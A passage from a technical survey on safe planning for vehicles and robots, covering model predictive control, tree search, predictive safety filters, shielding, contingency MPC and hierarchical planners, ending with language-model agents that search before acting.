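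*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this check with a method called Seq-AMPC. Its network produces the plan one input at a time, basing each input on the state the model predicts after the previous ones. The network learns directly from the model, with penalties for breaking constraints and for plans that do worse on the objective than the shifted plan. Training took 0.2 to 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 36 to 37 hours for each of Hose and colleagues' networks.

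Clement and colleagues also relax the cost test, because near the target the stored plan and the proposal both cost almost nothing, and a strict comparison rejects good proposals over tiny differences. They let a proposal exceed the stored plan's cost by up to a fraction $\eta$ of the last stage cost, with $\eta<1$. The plan's cost still falls at each step by at least $1-\eta$ times the stage cost, so the system converges. With $\eta=0.5$, the stage costs over the whole run add up to at most twice the cost of the first plan.

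The controller applied between 97.2% and 99.1% of the network's proposals on a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle avoiding obstacles and a robot arm. It replaced every rejected proposal with the stored plan, and it may have rejected some only for their cost, so the 1–3% rejected is not a rate of unsafe actions. Average costs were within 0.3% of those of full MPC on the runs that both controllers completed.

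The safety guarantee depends on the terminal set and the model. Clement and colleagues prove that the terminal set has the required properties for the vehicle and the robot arm, but they only check this on a dense sample of states for the quadcopter and the chain of masses. The safety proof also assumes that the system follows its model exactly, so a disturbance can invalidate the stored plan here too.

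### How quickly tree search improves its final choice

A tree search always has an action to return, but averaging a few hundred simulations gives no useful bound on that action's risk. Threshold UCT's theorem, for example, applies only as the number of simulations grows without limit, and the bound for CVaR-MCTS can require more than 100,000 visits to every node.

Researchers measure the quality of the final choice by its simple regret, the expected loss from taking that action instead of the best one. UCT comes from a gambling problem in which every play costs money, so it avoids actions that look bad. In planning, a simulated car crash does no harm and only the final choice matters, so it may be better to simulate the alternatives to the best-looking action more often than UCT does.

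Suppose two root actions have true values of 0.6 and 0.5, their averages have settled at those values, and $C=\sqrt2$. UCT tries the worse action about 900 times in the first 10,000 simulations, but only about 2,500 times in a million, where an even split would give it 500,000. The extra simulations add little information about the worse action, so the probability of confusing the two falls only as a power of the number of simulations, rather than exponentially as it would with an even split.

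Feldman and Domshlak (2012), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, use this idea in a tree search called BRUE. The first part of each simulation tries actions at random, and the rest follows the best actions known so far to estimate their value. Feldman and Domshlak prove that simple regret and the probability of a wrong choice both fall exponentially with planning time, while earlier algorithms with guarantees achieved only a polynomial rate.

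An exponential rate is better eventually, but it can be worse within a short time limit. Two invented error curves, $n^{-1/2}$ and $e^{-0.0005n}$, show how:

| Simulations $n$ | Polynomial error | Exponential error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

The polynomial curve is better for a planner that has to stop at 1,000 simulations. *Monte-Carlo Planning* (2013) describes the same trade-off between two real algorithms: UCT is designed to find a reasonably good action quickly, while BRUE is not specifically designed to do so. The designer therefore has to compare them at the number of simulations the computer can complete in the time available.

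### Most visits or highest average

An interrupted tree search may return a dangerous action even after finding the danger. Suppose action A has an average value of 0.8 after 500 simulations and action B has 0.6 after 100. The search then goes deeper into A's branch and finds that A always ends in a crash, which has a value of 0. Even if every further simulation of A returns 0, A's average stays above 0.6 for the next 166 simulations. If time runs out during those simulations, the planner takes A whether it selects by most visits or by highest average.

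After one more simulation, the two rules choose different actions, because B now has the higher average but only 100 visits, while A has 667. A planner that chooses the most-visited action will keep choosing A until B has had 567 more simulations, so it is slower than one that chooses by average to switch to a better action found late in the search.

Choosing the action with the highest average has the opposite weakness, because it can select an action that the search has hardly tried. An action that succeeds 70% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding in all of its first three simulations. Its average is then 1, and it is chosen over a well-tested action with an average of 0.9. Choosing the action with the most visits makes this error less likely.

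When the rules disagree, the planner can use any remaining time to simulate the two candidates further. It can also exclude actions below a minimum number of visits before comparing averages. But both rules use the same simulations, so they can agree on an unsafe action if the search has not reached the danger. If the model has no randomness, the planner can store a complete sequence of actions that brings the car safely to rest, and shift it after each step as MPC does. Otherwise, it needs a separate safety check on the chosen action.

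### Setting the time limit

The designer should first measure the slowest computations on the computer that will control the system, with its other programs running. The test cases should include states close to the limits, sudden changes of target and starts without a stored plan. Average times are a poor guide because some iterations take longer than others, and a solver that runs until it converges also varies in how many iterations it needs. For the three-, six- and nine-mass problems with a changing target, Zeilinger and colleagues found that the slowest iteration took between 5% and 18% longer than the average.

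Measurements alone can't guarantee the deadline. If an engineer records 299 independent solves under realistic conditions and sets the limit at the slowest, there is 95% confidence that at most 1% of later solves will take longer. A planner that makes ten decisions a second could still overrun every ten seconds on average. It therefore has to store a safe answer before it starts to optimise:

1. Predict the state at the moment the new action will take effect, because the car keeps moving while the planner computes.
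2. Shift the previous plan, check it from that state, and store it where the brakes can use it even if the planner stops responding.
3. Run the solver or the tree search until a fixed cut-off.
4. Check the new plan, and replace the stored one only if the new plan passes and its cost is acceptable.

The cut-off must leave time for the final check and for sending the command. If the planner has 100 milliseconds per decision, and predicting, storing, checking and sending take up to 20 in total, the solver gets at most 80. It can stop only between iterations, so if the slowest iteration takes 5 milliseconds, it should not start another after 75 milliseconds of solving. A tree search must also leave time for its slowest simulation and for any calculation after the search, such as RAMCP's linear program.

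The stored plan can fail the check in step 2 after a disturbance, so some designs include several fallbacks. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists three for a vehicle whose MPC solver times out: the latest safe path from the unfinished computation, a section of the previous plan, and a path that brings the vehicle to a stop. A separate controller can compute the stopping path in parallel with the main solver. The planner measures positions along the road from a new reference point at every step, so it has to update the previous plan before using it.

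## Backup controllers for when no safe plan is found

A stored plan lets the car act when its planner runs out of time. But a disturbance may have made that plan unsafe, and a car that uses a learned policy or a tree search may never have had a stored plan. In either case, the car needs a backup controller to correct the action or take over. The robot in Younger's study had no backup controller and carried out plans that had already failed their check.

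### Why a planner may return no plan

Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall and its planner returns no plan. At 15 m/s, no plan can stop the car in time, and a solver for convex problems can prove it. At 13 m/s, many safe plans exist, but a sampler that draws only mild braking will find none of them. If the distance sensor sends an invalid number, the solver may stop with an error, which doesn't show whether the car can stop in time.

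Once a problem is proved infeasible, more searching won't help, so the planner has to relax a constraint or hand over to a backup controller. A crash may still be avoidable, because the proof covers only plans of the chosen length that meet every margin. If the planner was designed to be recursively feasible, the proof also shows that one of the design's assumptions has failed, such as when a gust exceeds the assumed bound.

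If the search finds no plan but can't prove that none exists, the planner should not relax the collision limit yet. It should take the next action of its stored plan, if that plan still passes the check from the measured state, and search again from different starting guesses.

If the solver fails, the planner should discard the output, restart the solver and follow the stored plan in the meantime. If a measurement is invalid, the planner can't check the stored plan either, so it needs a backup that works without that sensor, such as full braking. A program that merges these cases into one error flag may drop a safety limit when a safe plan exists and the sampler just missed it.

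### The predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter sits between a controller and the brakes. The controller can be a learned policy, a tree search or a human driver, and it needs no safety guarantee of its own. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, state the filter's problem as

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \|u_0-u_{\text{proposed}}\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in\mathbb X,\quad u_k\in\mathbb U,\quad x_N\in\mathbb X_f .$$

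These are the constraints of ordinary MPC, including the terminal set $\mathbb X_f$. The objective contains only the change to the proposed action. At each step the filter works as follows:

1. It measures the state and receives the proposed action.
2. It looks for a plan that ends in the terminal set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal.
3. If it finds one, it applies the first action and stores the rest. A safe proposal passes through unchanged.
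4. If it finds none, it falls back on the rest of the last verified plan. It solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter, and the stored actions are already one solution.
5. If it has used up the stored plan, the system is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

The fallback is necessary even with an exact model, because Wabersich and Zeilinger allow the system to leave the terminal set after entering it. Their terminal controller only has to keep the system within its constraints from the time it enters the set.

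Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall at 13 m/s. If the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², the car can still stop with 1.5 m to spare, so the filter does nothing. If the policy proposes coasting, the filter brakes at 0.77 m/s², the least that still allows a stop. The car then has to brake fully from the next second and stops exactly at the wall. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that the filter only keeps the system safe and need not control it well.

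To allow for model error, the filter tightens its limits along the plan. If each limit is scaled to 1, step $i$ uses $1-\epsilon_i$, where

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{i/2}}{1-\rho^{1/2}} .$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the size of the tightening, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can remove a deviation from the plan. A $\rho$ close to 1 means slow correction. The filter also restricts its plans to regions where the learned model's uncertainty is low.

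Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every $\epsilon>0$, the filter tolerates model error up to some positive bound. If the first problem is feasible and the error stays within that bound with a chosen probability, the system stays safe at all times with at least that probability. The theorem doesn't give the bound, so they suggest finding it by simulation, reducing the permitted error until every sampled run is safe. This is weaker evidence than a proof.

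### A filter around a learning pendulum

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that a learning policy had to swing upright. The angle, measured from 0° hanging down to 180° upright, had to stay between −60° and 185°, so the pendulum could overshoot by only 5°. The policy switched between the extremes of its input. The model started with little data, all from around the hanging position, and learned from the new data after each episode of 70 steps.

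The filter planned 20 steps ahead. Its terminal set contained angles within 30° of hanging and speeds of up to 30° per second, and the terminal controller applied no input inside this set. With $\rho=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the limits at the end of each plan were 38% tighter than the real ones.

The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, or 30 seconds, without having broken a limit. The same learning policy broke the limits without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. The experiment covers one simulated system and doesn't give a failure rate over repeated runs.

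### Returning to the safe set after a disturbance

A large disturbance can make even the filter's problem infeasible. Softening the state limits with slack variables restores a solution, but it doesn't ensure that the system returns to safety. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery step. The filter first computes the smallest violation that allows a plan, with a heavy penalty on violating the terminal condition. It then looks for an action that needs no larger violation and is as close as possible to the proposed one.

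The limits are slightly tighter at each later step of the plan, so the total violation must shrink as the plan moves forward, and it converges to zero if there are no further disturbances. In simulation, a car with a target speed of 5 m/s started outside its limits on heading and distance from the centre line and returned to the safe set from every starting point shown.

The recovery step is useful only for violations that the system can undo, because the proof requires a function that can reduce the terminal violation from states outside the safe set. A car that has drifted out of its lane can steer back. No such function exists for the car approaching the wall at 15 m/s, because its stopping margin can never grow.

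### Model predictive shielding and barrier functions

Model predictive shielding replaces the filter's optimisation with a yes-or-no test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) combines a learned policy with a backup policy. The shield simulates the proposed action for one step and checks whether the backup policy could keep the system safe starting from the resulting state. If so, the learned action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts, which is safe because the current state passed the same check one step earlier.

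In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), the backup consists of a recovery policy that drives the system towards a resting point and a linear controller that then holds it there.

A third kind of filter uses a control barrier function $h$, as Younger's planner did, but checks only the next step. It chooses the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

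$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k),$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For the car, $h$ can be the stopping margin $d-v^2/4$, and $\gamma=0.5$ lets the car use up at most half of it per second. The table shows what each filter does from 13 m/s and 50 m if the policy keeps proposing to coast:

| Filter | What the designer needs | Braking in the first four seconds (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | A model, a terminal set and a fast solver | 0.77, 2, 2, 2 |
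| Model predictive shielding | A model, a backup policy and a set where it stays safe | 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| Barrier function, $\gamma=0.5$ | A model and a function $h$ valid wherever the system may go | 1.37, 1.64, 1.79, 1.87 |

The barrier filter intervenes earliest. If the policy proposed braking at 1 m/s², the barrier filter would raise it to 1.37 m/s², while the other two would accept it. With $\gamma=1$ it would act exactly like the predictive filter here, but only because the car's stopping margin describes every safe state. For most systems, nobody can compute a function that does this. According to Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 paper, designers must either accept a cautious approximation or limit themselves to systems with three or four state variables.

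A predictive filter can start from a small terminal set and extend it by planning, so it usually rejects fewer safe actions than a shield. A shield is more restrictive when its single backup policy is poor, since it rejects every state from which that policy fails, even if another plan would work. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses a related weakness. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the method as looking for the way back to safety that earns the most reward. The 2025 paper notes that all the shielding methods still need a description of the safe states.

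### Contingency MPC

A filter checks the controller's plan one action at a time. Contingency MPC instead optimises a preferred plan and a cautious plan together, and requires both to begin with the same action. Suppose the wall is a closed gate that usually opens before the car arrives. The preferred plan drives through at 13 m/s, and the cautious plan stops in front of the gate. Their shared first action has to leave room for the stop, so the car brakes at 0.77 m/s² or more for the first second. The car can then still stop if the gate stays closed, and may have lost less than 1 m/s if the gate opens during that second.

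In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, Alsterda and Gerdes (2021) tested contingency control on a full-size automated vehicle as an obstacle suddenly appeared at the roadside. The controller's cautious plan protects the car only from the hazard the designer has identified.

Geurts, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *A Contingency Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Learning*, give the two plans different models. The cautious plan $\bar u$ uses robust MPC with a bound on the disturbance. The preferred plan $\hat u$ uses a model that learns from data. In their driving example, the planner minimises

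$$P\,H(\bar u)+(1-P)\,H(\hat u)\quad\text{with}\quad \bar u_0=\hat u_0 ,$$

where $H$ penalises departures from the target speed, strong acceleration and abrupt changes, and $P$ sets the weight of the cautious plan.

The paper's main theorem states that if the combined problem is feasible now, it will be feasible at the next step for every disturbance within the bound. It assumes that the robust planner alone has this property, that the learned correction stays within the disturbance bound, and that the preferred plan's state limits are no tighter than the cautious plan's. The theorem holds because the car applies the cautious plan's first action, so a new cautious plan exists at the next step, and the planner can copy its actions into the preferred plan.

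These assumptions don't guarantee that the copying step works, because the learned model predicts slightly different states for the same actions, and those states may lie outside the preferred plan's limits. A second theorem avoids the problem by making these limits soft, and requires only that the robust planner be recursively feasible. The simulations use this soft-limit version.

In the simulations, a car merged into a lane with another car whose reactions it had to learn. Over 231 combinations of starting speeds, the contingency planner merged in front 88 times and robust MPC 72 times, with average driving costs of 2.14 and 2.89 respectively. Both kept the safety distance. A planner that used only the learned model merged in front even more often, but it came as much as 0.98 m too close, without colliding. Sometimes the contingency planner tried to go first and then had to drop back,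 which raised its driving cost.

These results exclude 11 starting points for the contingency planner and 12 for robust MPC, because no plan could guarantee safety from them. Another backup would have to handle those cases. The planner was also too slow in one merge, averaging 0.7 seconds per decision and once taking 2.5 seconds, when it was supposed to act every 0.25 seconds.

In 100 simulated merges, *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) also found that driving was significantly safer when the planner considered multiple predictions of what the other cars would do. *Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC* (2026) extends the shared first action to groups of vehicles. Each vehicle has a safe plan and a fast plan that ignores the other vehicles, and the method keeps the safe plan's guarantees.

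### Relaxing constraints in order of priority

Some limits matter less than others, and the planner can relax these when no plan satisfies them all. Suppose the car has a comfort limit of 1.5 m/s² on braking. At 13 m/s with 50 m left, it can't stop within that limit, but it can if the planner raises the limit to 1.69 m/s². At 15 m/s it would need 2.25 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, so relaxing the comfort limit can't prevent a crash. The best remaining objective is to minimize impact speed, which full braking reduces to 5 m/s.

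*Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (Quan, Jeddi and colleagues, 2025) automates this order for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The planner never relaxes the collision-avoidance constraint. It first tries relaxing only the limit on jerk (how abruptly the braking changes). If that isn't enough, it also relaxes the limit on braking. In each case it computes the smallest relaxation that makes a safe plan possible, then finds the best plan within the relaxed limits. Every plan must end with the car stopped.

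Computing the relaxation takes time, so Quan and colleagues train neural networks to do it. For each level of relaxation, one network estimates how much to relax the limits and another predicts whether that level will be enough.

In the simulation, the car detects after 2.5 seconds that the pedestrian's movement has left the car 1 m less room than predicted. Relaxing the jerk limit alone is not enough, so the planner relaxes both limits. At about 3.6 seconds, relaxing the jerk limit alone is enough again, and the car stops without hitting the pedestrian. The exact calculation also stops the car, but it takes longer.

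Quan and colleagues compared this with ordinary soft constraints, where penalty weights determine which limit the planner relaxes. With weights of 10 on jerk and 1,500 on braking, the planner mainly relaxed jerk, as intended. With 100,000 on jerk and 10 on braking, it mainly relaxed braking. They conclude that tuning the weights can't guarantee a strict order and becomes harder as the number of limits grows.

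The method's safety theorem assumes a known bound on the error of the network that estimates the relaxation. It sets no condition on the network that predicts feasibility, which could wrongly indicate that jerk alone is enough. The pedestrian's unpredicted movement must also stay within a bound. If it doesn't, the algorithm reports failure and exits, so the designer still has to specify what the car does then.

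### When the filter has the same wrong model

A filter that uses the planner's model has the same model errors as the planner. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 1.5 m/s², a filter designed for dry roads lets it brake at just 0.77 m/s² in the first second. The car hits the wall at 6.1 m/s, compared with 4.4 m/s if it had braked fully from the start. Barrier functions have the same weakness. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states that their guarantees require an accurate model, and uses data to learn how model errors affect the barrier function.

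A safer design gives the filter a more pessimistic model than the planner, as Geurts and colleagues do for the cautious plan. A filter that assumes 1.5 m/s² protects the car on both roads but makes it approach the wall more slowly. The filter protects only against errors within its bound. The planner and filter may also share a camera, and if it misses a pedestrian, neither will stop the car.

### When stopping is dangerous

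Many backups bring the system to a stop, and Quan and colleagues assume that a stationary car always satisfies the collision limit. But a car that stops in its lane on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight. Even where stopping is safe, the vehicle may not have enough room to stop.

Besides a standstill, the terminal set could be a place on the hard shoulder, a circling pattern for an aircraft, or a safe following distance behind another car. Each must stay safe for as long as the system may need to remain there. A following distance is safe only if the car in front brakes no harder than the designer assumed, and a hard shoulder may be blocked.

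### Oscillation and stalling

Switching between a policy and its backup can make a system jerky. In the shielding example, the car brakes fully for three seconds, coasts for one because the policy's proposal has become acceptable again, and then brakes fully until it stops. Geurts and colleagues mention erratic switching as a drawback of separate backup plans. A robot can also stay safe but never finish its task if its policy keeps proposing the same blocked move and the backup keeps replacing it with standing still.

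One remedy is to train the policy with the filter in place, so that it learns what its proposals lead to. The training can also penalise the filter's interventions. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that the size of a correction can jump between similar states and usually doesn't show how dangerous the proposal was. They suggest penalising the smallest necessary constraint violation instead, because it changes continuously with the state.

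Contingency MPC avoids switching because it chooses one action for both plans, but it can still reverse its decision about merging, and it needs more computing time. A barrier function with a small $\gamma$ smooths the braking by starting it earlier, but this also slows the car when it was already safe. None of the safety theorems for these filters guarantees that the system will finish its task.

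## Choosing between the two planners or combining them

A safety filter or backup controller works with either planner, so the choice between MPC and tree search depends mostly on the problem. Different parts of the same problem often suit different planners. For example, a car picks its lane from a short list but its steering angle from a continuous range. Many vehicles and robots therefore use tree search to pick the manoeuvre and MPC to compute the motion.

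### Six questions about the problem

The choice between the planners depends partly on whether the actions are continuous or discrete. For ten steps of braking, an MPC solver has ten numbers to adjust, and the slope of the cost shows which way to move each one. A tree search would have to divide the braking range into levels, and five levels over ten steps already make 9.8 million sequences. With discrete actions, such as choosing a lane or gear, the solver has no slope to follow. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that MPC may then need time-consuming mixed-integer programming, so discrete actions favour tree search.

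If the problem is close to convex, a solver finds the best plan or proves that none exists, which a tree search can't match. An obstacle that the car can pass on either side already makes the problem non-convex, and some rules are harder still. In motor racing, a driver defending a lead may move across to block the car behind only once. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) defines a violation as the sequence "not blocking, blocking, not blocking, blocking" over four moments. Most small changes in steering neither create nor remove this sequence, so a solver has no gradient to follow. The paper uses a tree search to choose the sideways moves.

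The choice of planner depends partly on whether random outcomes or other agents' replies change which plan is best. A gust that moves a car 10 cm sideways usually doesn't, and tube MPC can absorb it. A driver who may or may not let the car merge does change the best plan. A tree search can plan differently for each reply, and MPC can do the same if there are only a few. For example, Zhang, Han and Grammatico choose a gap in traffic by solving a small game between the vehicles, then use branch MPC to allow for different responses (*Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*). With three possible replies at each of ten steps, however, there are 59,049 futures for every sequence of actions, and sampling them in a tree is more practical. Bertsekas suggests an approximation that takes less computation: treat only the first step as random and give later disturbances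 typical values. This suits the objective better than safety limits, because typical values can leave out dangerous conditions such as a wet road.

If a limit must hold at every step, MPC with hard constraints is the natural choice. A tree search can also work, but its guarantee then comes from a shield or a safety filter. If the limit applies to an average, Threshold UCT can divide the budget among possible outcomes, which ordinary MPC doesn't do.

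The choice of planner depends partly on how long a decision may take. MPC can run in tens of milliseconds on a vehicle, but it doesn't always finish within its time limit. In *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025), the solver took 60–70 milliseconds on average in tests with a real racing car. It reached its 100-millisecond limit in 64 of 1,158 problems, and the car then continued with its last successful plan. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), 12% of solves reached the limit when it was 120 milliseconds, and 55% did when it was 30 milliseconds. In one run, the interrupted solver's first predicted step matched the vehicle model exactly only 34% of the time. The typical error was under a millimetre, but a few errors were much larger. A tree search can stop whenever it has to, though the answer it returns isn't necessarily safe.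 *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (2025) gives this ability to stop early as a reason to use tree search for decisions such as lane changes.

If the designer can find a terminal set, MPC with an exact model provably stays feasible. Without one, the designer needs a long horizon or a separate backup. Switching to tree search doesn't help, because its value function only estimates what happens beyond the tree.

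| Question | Favours MPC | Favours tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Are the actions continuous or discrete? | Continuous | Discrete |
| Is the problem close to convex? | Yes | No, because of separate routes or rules about patterns |
| Do random outcomes or replies matter? | Small disturbances, or a few possible replies | Many outcomes that change the best plan |
| Must a limit hold at every step? | Yes | No, the limit applies to an average |
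| How long may a decision take? | Tens of milliseconds, with a stored plan | A varying amount of time, with a separate safety check |
| Can the designer find a terminal set? | Yes | Neither answer favours tree search |

The fourth question overrides the first three. If a limit must hold at every step, a designer who picks tree search because the actions are discrete also has to build the shield or filter.

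### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

MPC adds a terminal cost at the end of its plan, and AlphaZero applies a value network at the end of its tree. Bertsekas treats both as the same method. Each optimises over a limited number of steps using a model and relies on an approximation $\tilde J$ of the cost of everything later. If $g$ is the stage cost, the true optimal cost $J^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation,

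$$J^*(x)=\min_u\big\{g(x,u)+J^*(f(x,u))\big\}.$$

Newton's method solves an equation by replacing its curve with the tangent at the current guess and solving that simpler equation. Bertsekas shows that one-step lookahead does the same to the Bellman equation. The guess is $\tilde J$, and the Newton step gives the cost that the controller achieves.

The earlier one-variable example, $x^+=x+u$ with stage cost $\tfrac12(x^2+u^2)$, shows how fast this works. Near the target, where the input limits don't matter, the optimal cost is $\tfrac12Kx^2$ and the Bellman equation becomes

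$$K=F(K)=1+\frac{K}{1+K},$$

with the solution $K^*=1.618$. Suppose the terminal cost uses $K=1$, which is 38% too low. One-step lookahead then applies $-0.5x$, and the cost of doing so forever has $K=1.667$, only 3% above the optimum. The tangent to $F$ at $K=1$ has height 1.5 and slope 0.25, and solving $K=1.5+0.25(K-1)$ also gives 1.667.

Two-step lookahead first improves the guess from 1 to $F(1)=1.5$ and then takes the Newton step from there. This gives the earlier controller that applies $-0.6x$, with a result of 1.619, within 0.1% of the optimum. If the terminal cost is zero, one-step lookahead never moves the system, because moving has a cost and no benefit within one step. Two-step lookahead with zero terminal cost gives 1.667. A longer lookahead can therefore work with a guess that is too poor for a short one.

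Bertsekas uses this to explain why AlphaZero plays much better with search than its policy network does alone, and he considers training secondary to the lookahead. He concludes that only the first step of the lookahead has to be exact, because the later steps just improve the starting point for Newton's method. He therefore warns that discarding actions at the root, as MCTS often does, can seriously harm the result.

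The theory fits MPC better than it fits games. Bertsekas notes that AlphaZero would be closer to MPC if its opponent were fixed and predictable. When the opponent also optimises, the Bellman equation can lose the curvature that helps Newton's method converge. He adds that in finite problems with discounting, a long enough lookahead is optimal however poor the value estimate. But this assumes the lookahead considers every action. KataGo searches selectively, and it still lost its ring-shaped groups after millions of simulations.

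Constraints need separate treatment. If a crash has infinite cost, then $J^*$ is infinite for a car at 13 m/s, 37 m from the wall, and any finite estimate has infinite error. A small error in the value function elsewhere doesn't help, because the planner needs the exact boundary of the safe states. Bertsekas leaves this to a calculation, done before the system runs, of the states from which it can stay within its limits. The designer can instead replace the limits with penalties, which have the weaknesses described earlier. *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control* (2022) extends the Newton argument to problems with limits on states and inputs, but its results bound the cost and don't identify the safe states.

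### A robot that chooses stepping stones by tree search

*Learning Feasible Transitions for Efficient Contact Planning* (Akizhanov, Dhédin and colleagues, 2024) combines the two planners to move a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, across a field of stepping stones. The task involves a discrete choice of stones and continuous motion between them. Each test field started as a grid of 35 stones between 7 and 9.7 cm wide, with nine removed at random and the rest shifted.

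A node of the tree records which stone each foot is on, and an action moves the feet to new stones. The search discards moves that would cross the legs or stretch them too far. When it finds a route to the goal, a nonlinear MPC controller tries to walk the robot along the whole route in a physics simulator. MPC runs only on complete routes because running it on every move inside the tree would take too long. If the robot reaches the goal, the search ends. Otherwise the search backs up a negative reward along the route and continues.

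As is typical of combined planners, the search can propose moves that the robot can't make. A jump can be short enough for the legs and still be impossible because the robot arrives too fast or lands off balance. With only the leg checks, the search needed 5.8 MPC simulations on average to find a workable jumping route, so nearly five routes failed for each one that worked. The negative reward for a failed route also lowers the value of every move on it, including moves that the robot could make.

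Akizhanov and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 130,000 recorded moves to predict whether MPC can carry out a move. A second network predicts the robot's state after each move, since the next jump depends on how the last one ended. The search discards moves that the classifier rates as unlikely to work. This cut the average number of simulations from 5.8 to 4.1 and the search time by more than half. The second network also adjusts the target positions to compensate for MPC's usual landing errors, which nearly doubled the success rate on the smallest stones.

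The classifier doesn't remove the fault. It was right about 82% of jumping moves in validation, and small errors add up along a route. If each of eight jumps works with probability 0.9, independently, the whole route works only 43% of the time. The training labels are also lenient, because a move counts as successful if the feet land within 8 cm of their targets, while even the corner of a 7 cm stone is only 5 cm from its centre. The final MPC simulation catches these mistakes.

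The table shows results on the smallest stones, with and without extra guidance towards moves that the networks rate as safe and accurate:

| Gait | Extra guidance | Workable route found | MPC simulations | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | No | 80% | 5.27 | 12.1 s |
| Jumping | Yes | 77% | 2.54 | 4.6 s |
| Trotting | No | 56% | 3.60 | 14.5 s |
| Trotting | Yes | 52% | 3.11 | 13.9 s |

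A policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded about a fifth as often on these stones, but Akizhanov and colleagues could not train it on stones smaller than 12 cm. The search is fast enough for planning before the robot sets off, but too slow to react to a stone that shifts. The later *Simultaneous Contact Sequence and Patch Planning for Dynamic Locomotion* (2025) separates contact planning from faster motion control. A real Go2 climbed an 18 cm box by following a contact plan found in simulation, while MPC recomputed the robot's motion about 30 times a second. For a humanoid robot, the same method found 65 collision-free climbs, but some of them violated the dynamics.

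### Keeping the manoeuvre within reach of the lower planner

Automated cars have the same fault. *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (2020) gives the example of a lane change for which the motion planner finds no feasible path but cannot reverse the decision. Tests can hide the problem. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Behavior Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2023) assumes perfect prediction and control, so no manoeuvre in its tests can fail for this reason.

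Suppose the tree search for the car and the wall assumes the brakes can decelerate the car at 2.5 m/s², when they can only manage 2 m/s². With the car 50 m from the wall and moving at 15 m/s, the search plans to stop in 45 m. The MPC layer uses the correct deceleration and finds no feasible plan, because the car needs 56.25 m to stop, and by then it is too late to avoid the wall by braking.

One remedy is to compute the motion before scoring the manoeuvre. In Huang and colleagues' racing planner, each simulated sequence of sideways moves goes to a lower planner, which computes trajectories for both cars subject to collision limits. The tree then receives a score based on which car leads and whether either broke a racing rule. Each simulation therefore includes an optimisation problem, which limits how many simulations the search can run. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the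 tree to find several safe candidate trajectories, and a learned function then picks the most human-like one.

A contract between the layers takes less computation at run time. In *Safe Hierarchical Model Predictive Control and Planning for Autonomous Systems* (2022), the lower controller is guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance of any plan that respects agreed limits. The upper planner uses that distance as a safety margin, as in tube MPC, and the paper proves that this planner stays feasible. The paper's upper planner uses MPC, so a tree search in its place would have to enforce the same limits on every branch. For the car, the contract would set a limit of 2 m/s², and the search would have planned to slow down earlier.

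The lower planner must also be able to report failure. In *Model Predictive Control Based Trajectory Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), it sends feasibility information to the upper level, which can then relax a traffic rule when an evasive manoeuvre is the only way to avoid a crash. Until a new plan arrives, the car follows a stored fallback path.

### Language-model agents that search before acting

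A language-model agent chooses actions such as clicking on a web page, editing a file or calling another program (a tool call). Many agents pick one action at a time without looking ahead. Others search a tree in which a language model proposes the actions and usually scores the results. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an early system, RAP, in which one language model proposes actions, predicts their effects and evaluates its own reasoning inside MCTS. On block-stacking puzzles, a 33-billion-parameter model using RAP did better than the larger GPT-4 reasoning without search.

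Tree search requires a planner that can try an action, look at the result and go back. A Go program can do this because its trial moves never reach the real board. A web agent can't compare three wordings of an email by sending each one, because it can't undo a sent email. The problem is easy to avoid when the planner has a complete copy of the state. According to *TreeFlex* (2026), the programming agent SWE-Search stores each version of the code in a tree of saved states, so it can return to any of them. Some web agents instead reset the site and replay their earlier clicks, which fails if a click changed something permanently.

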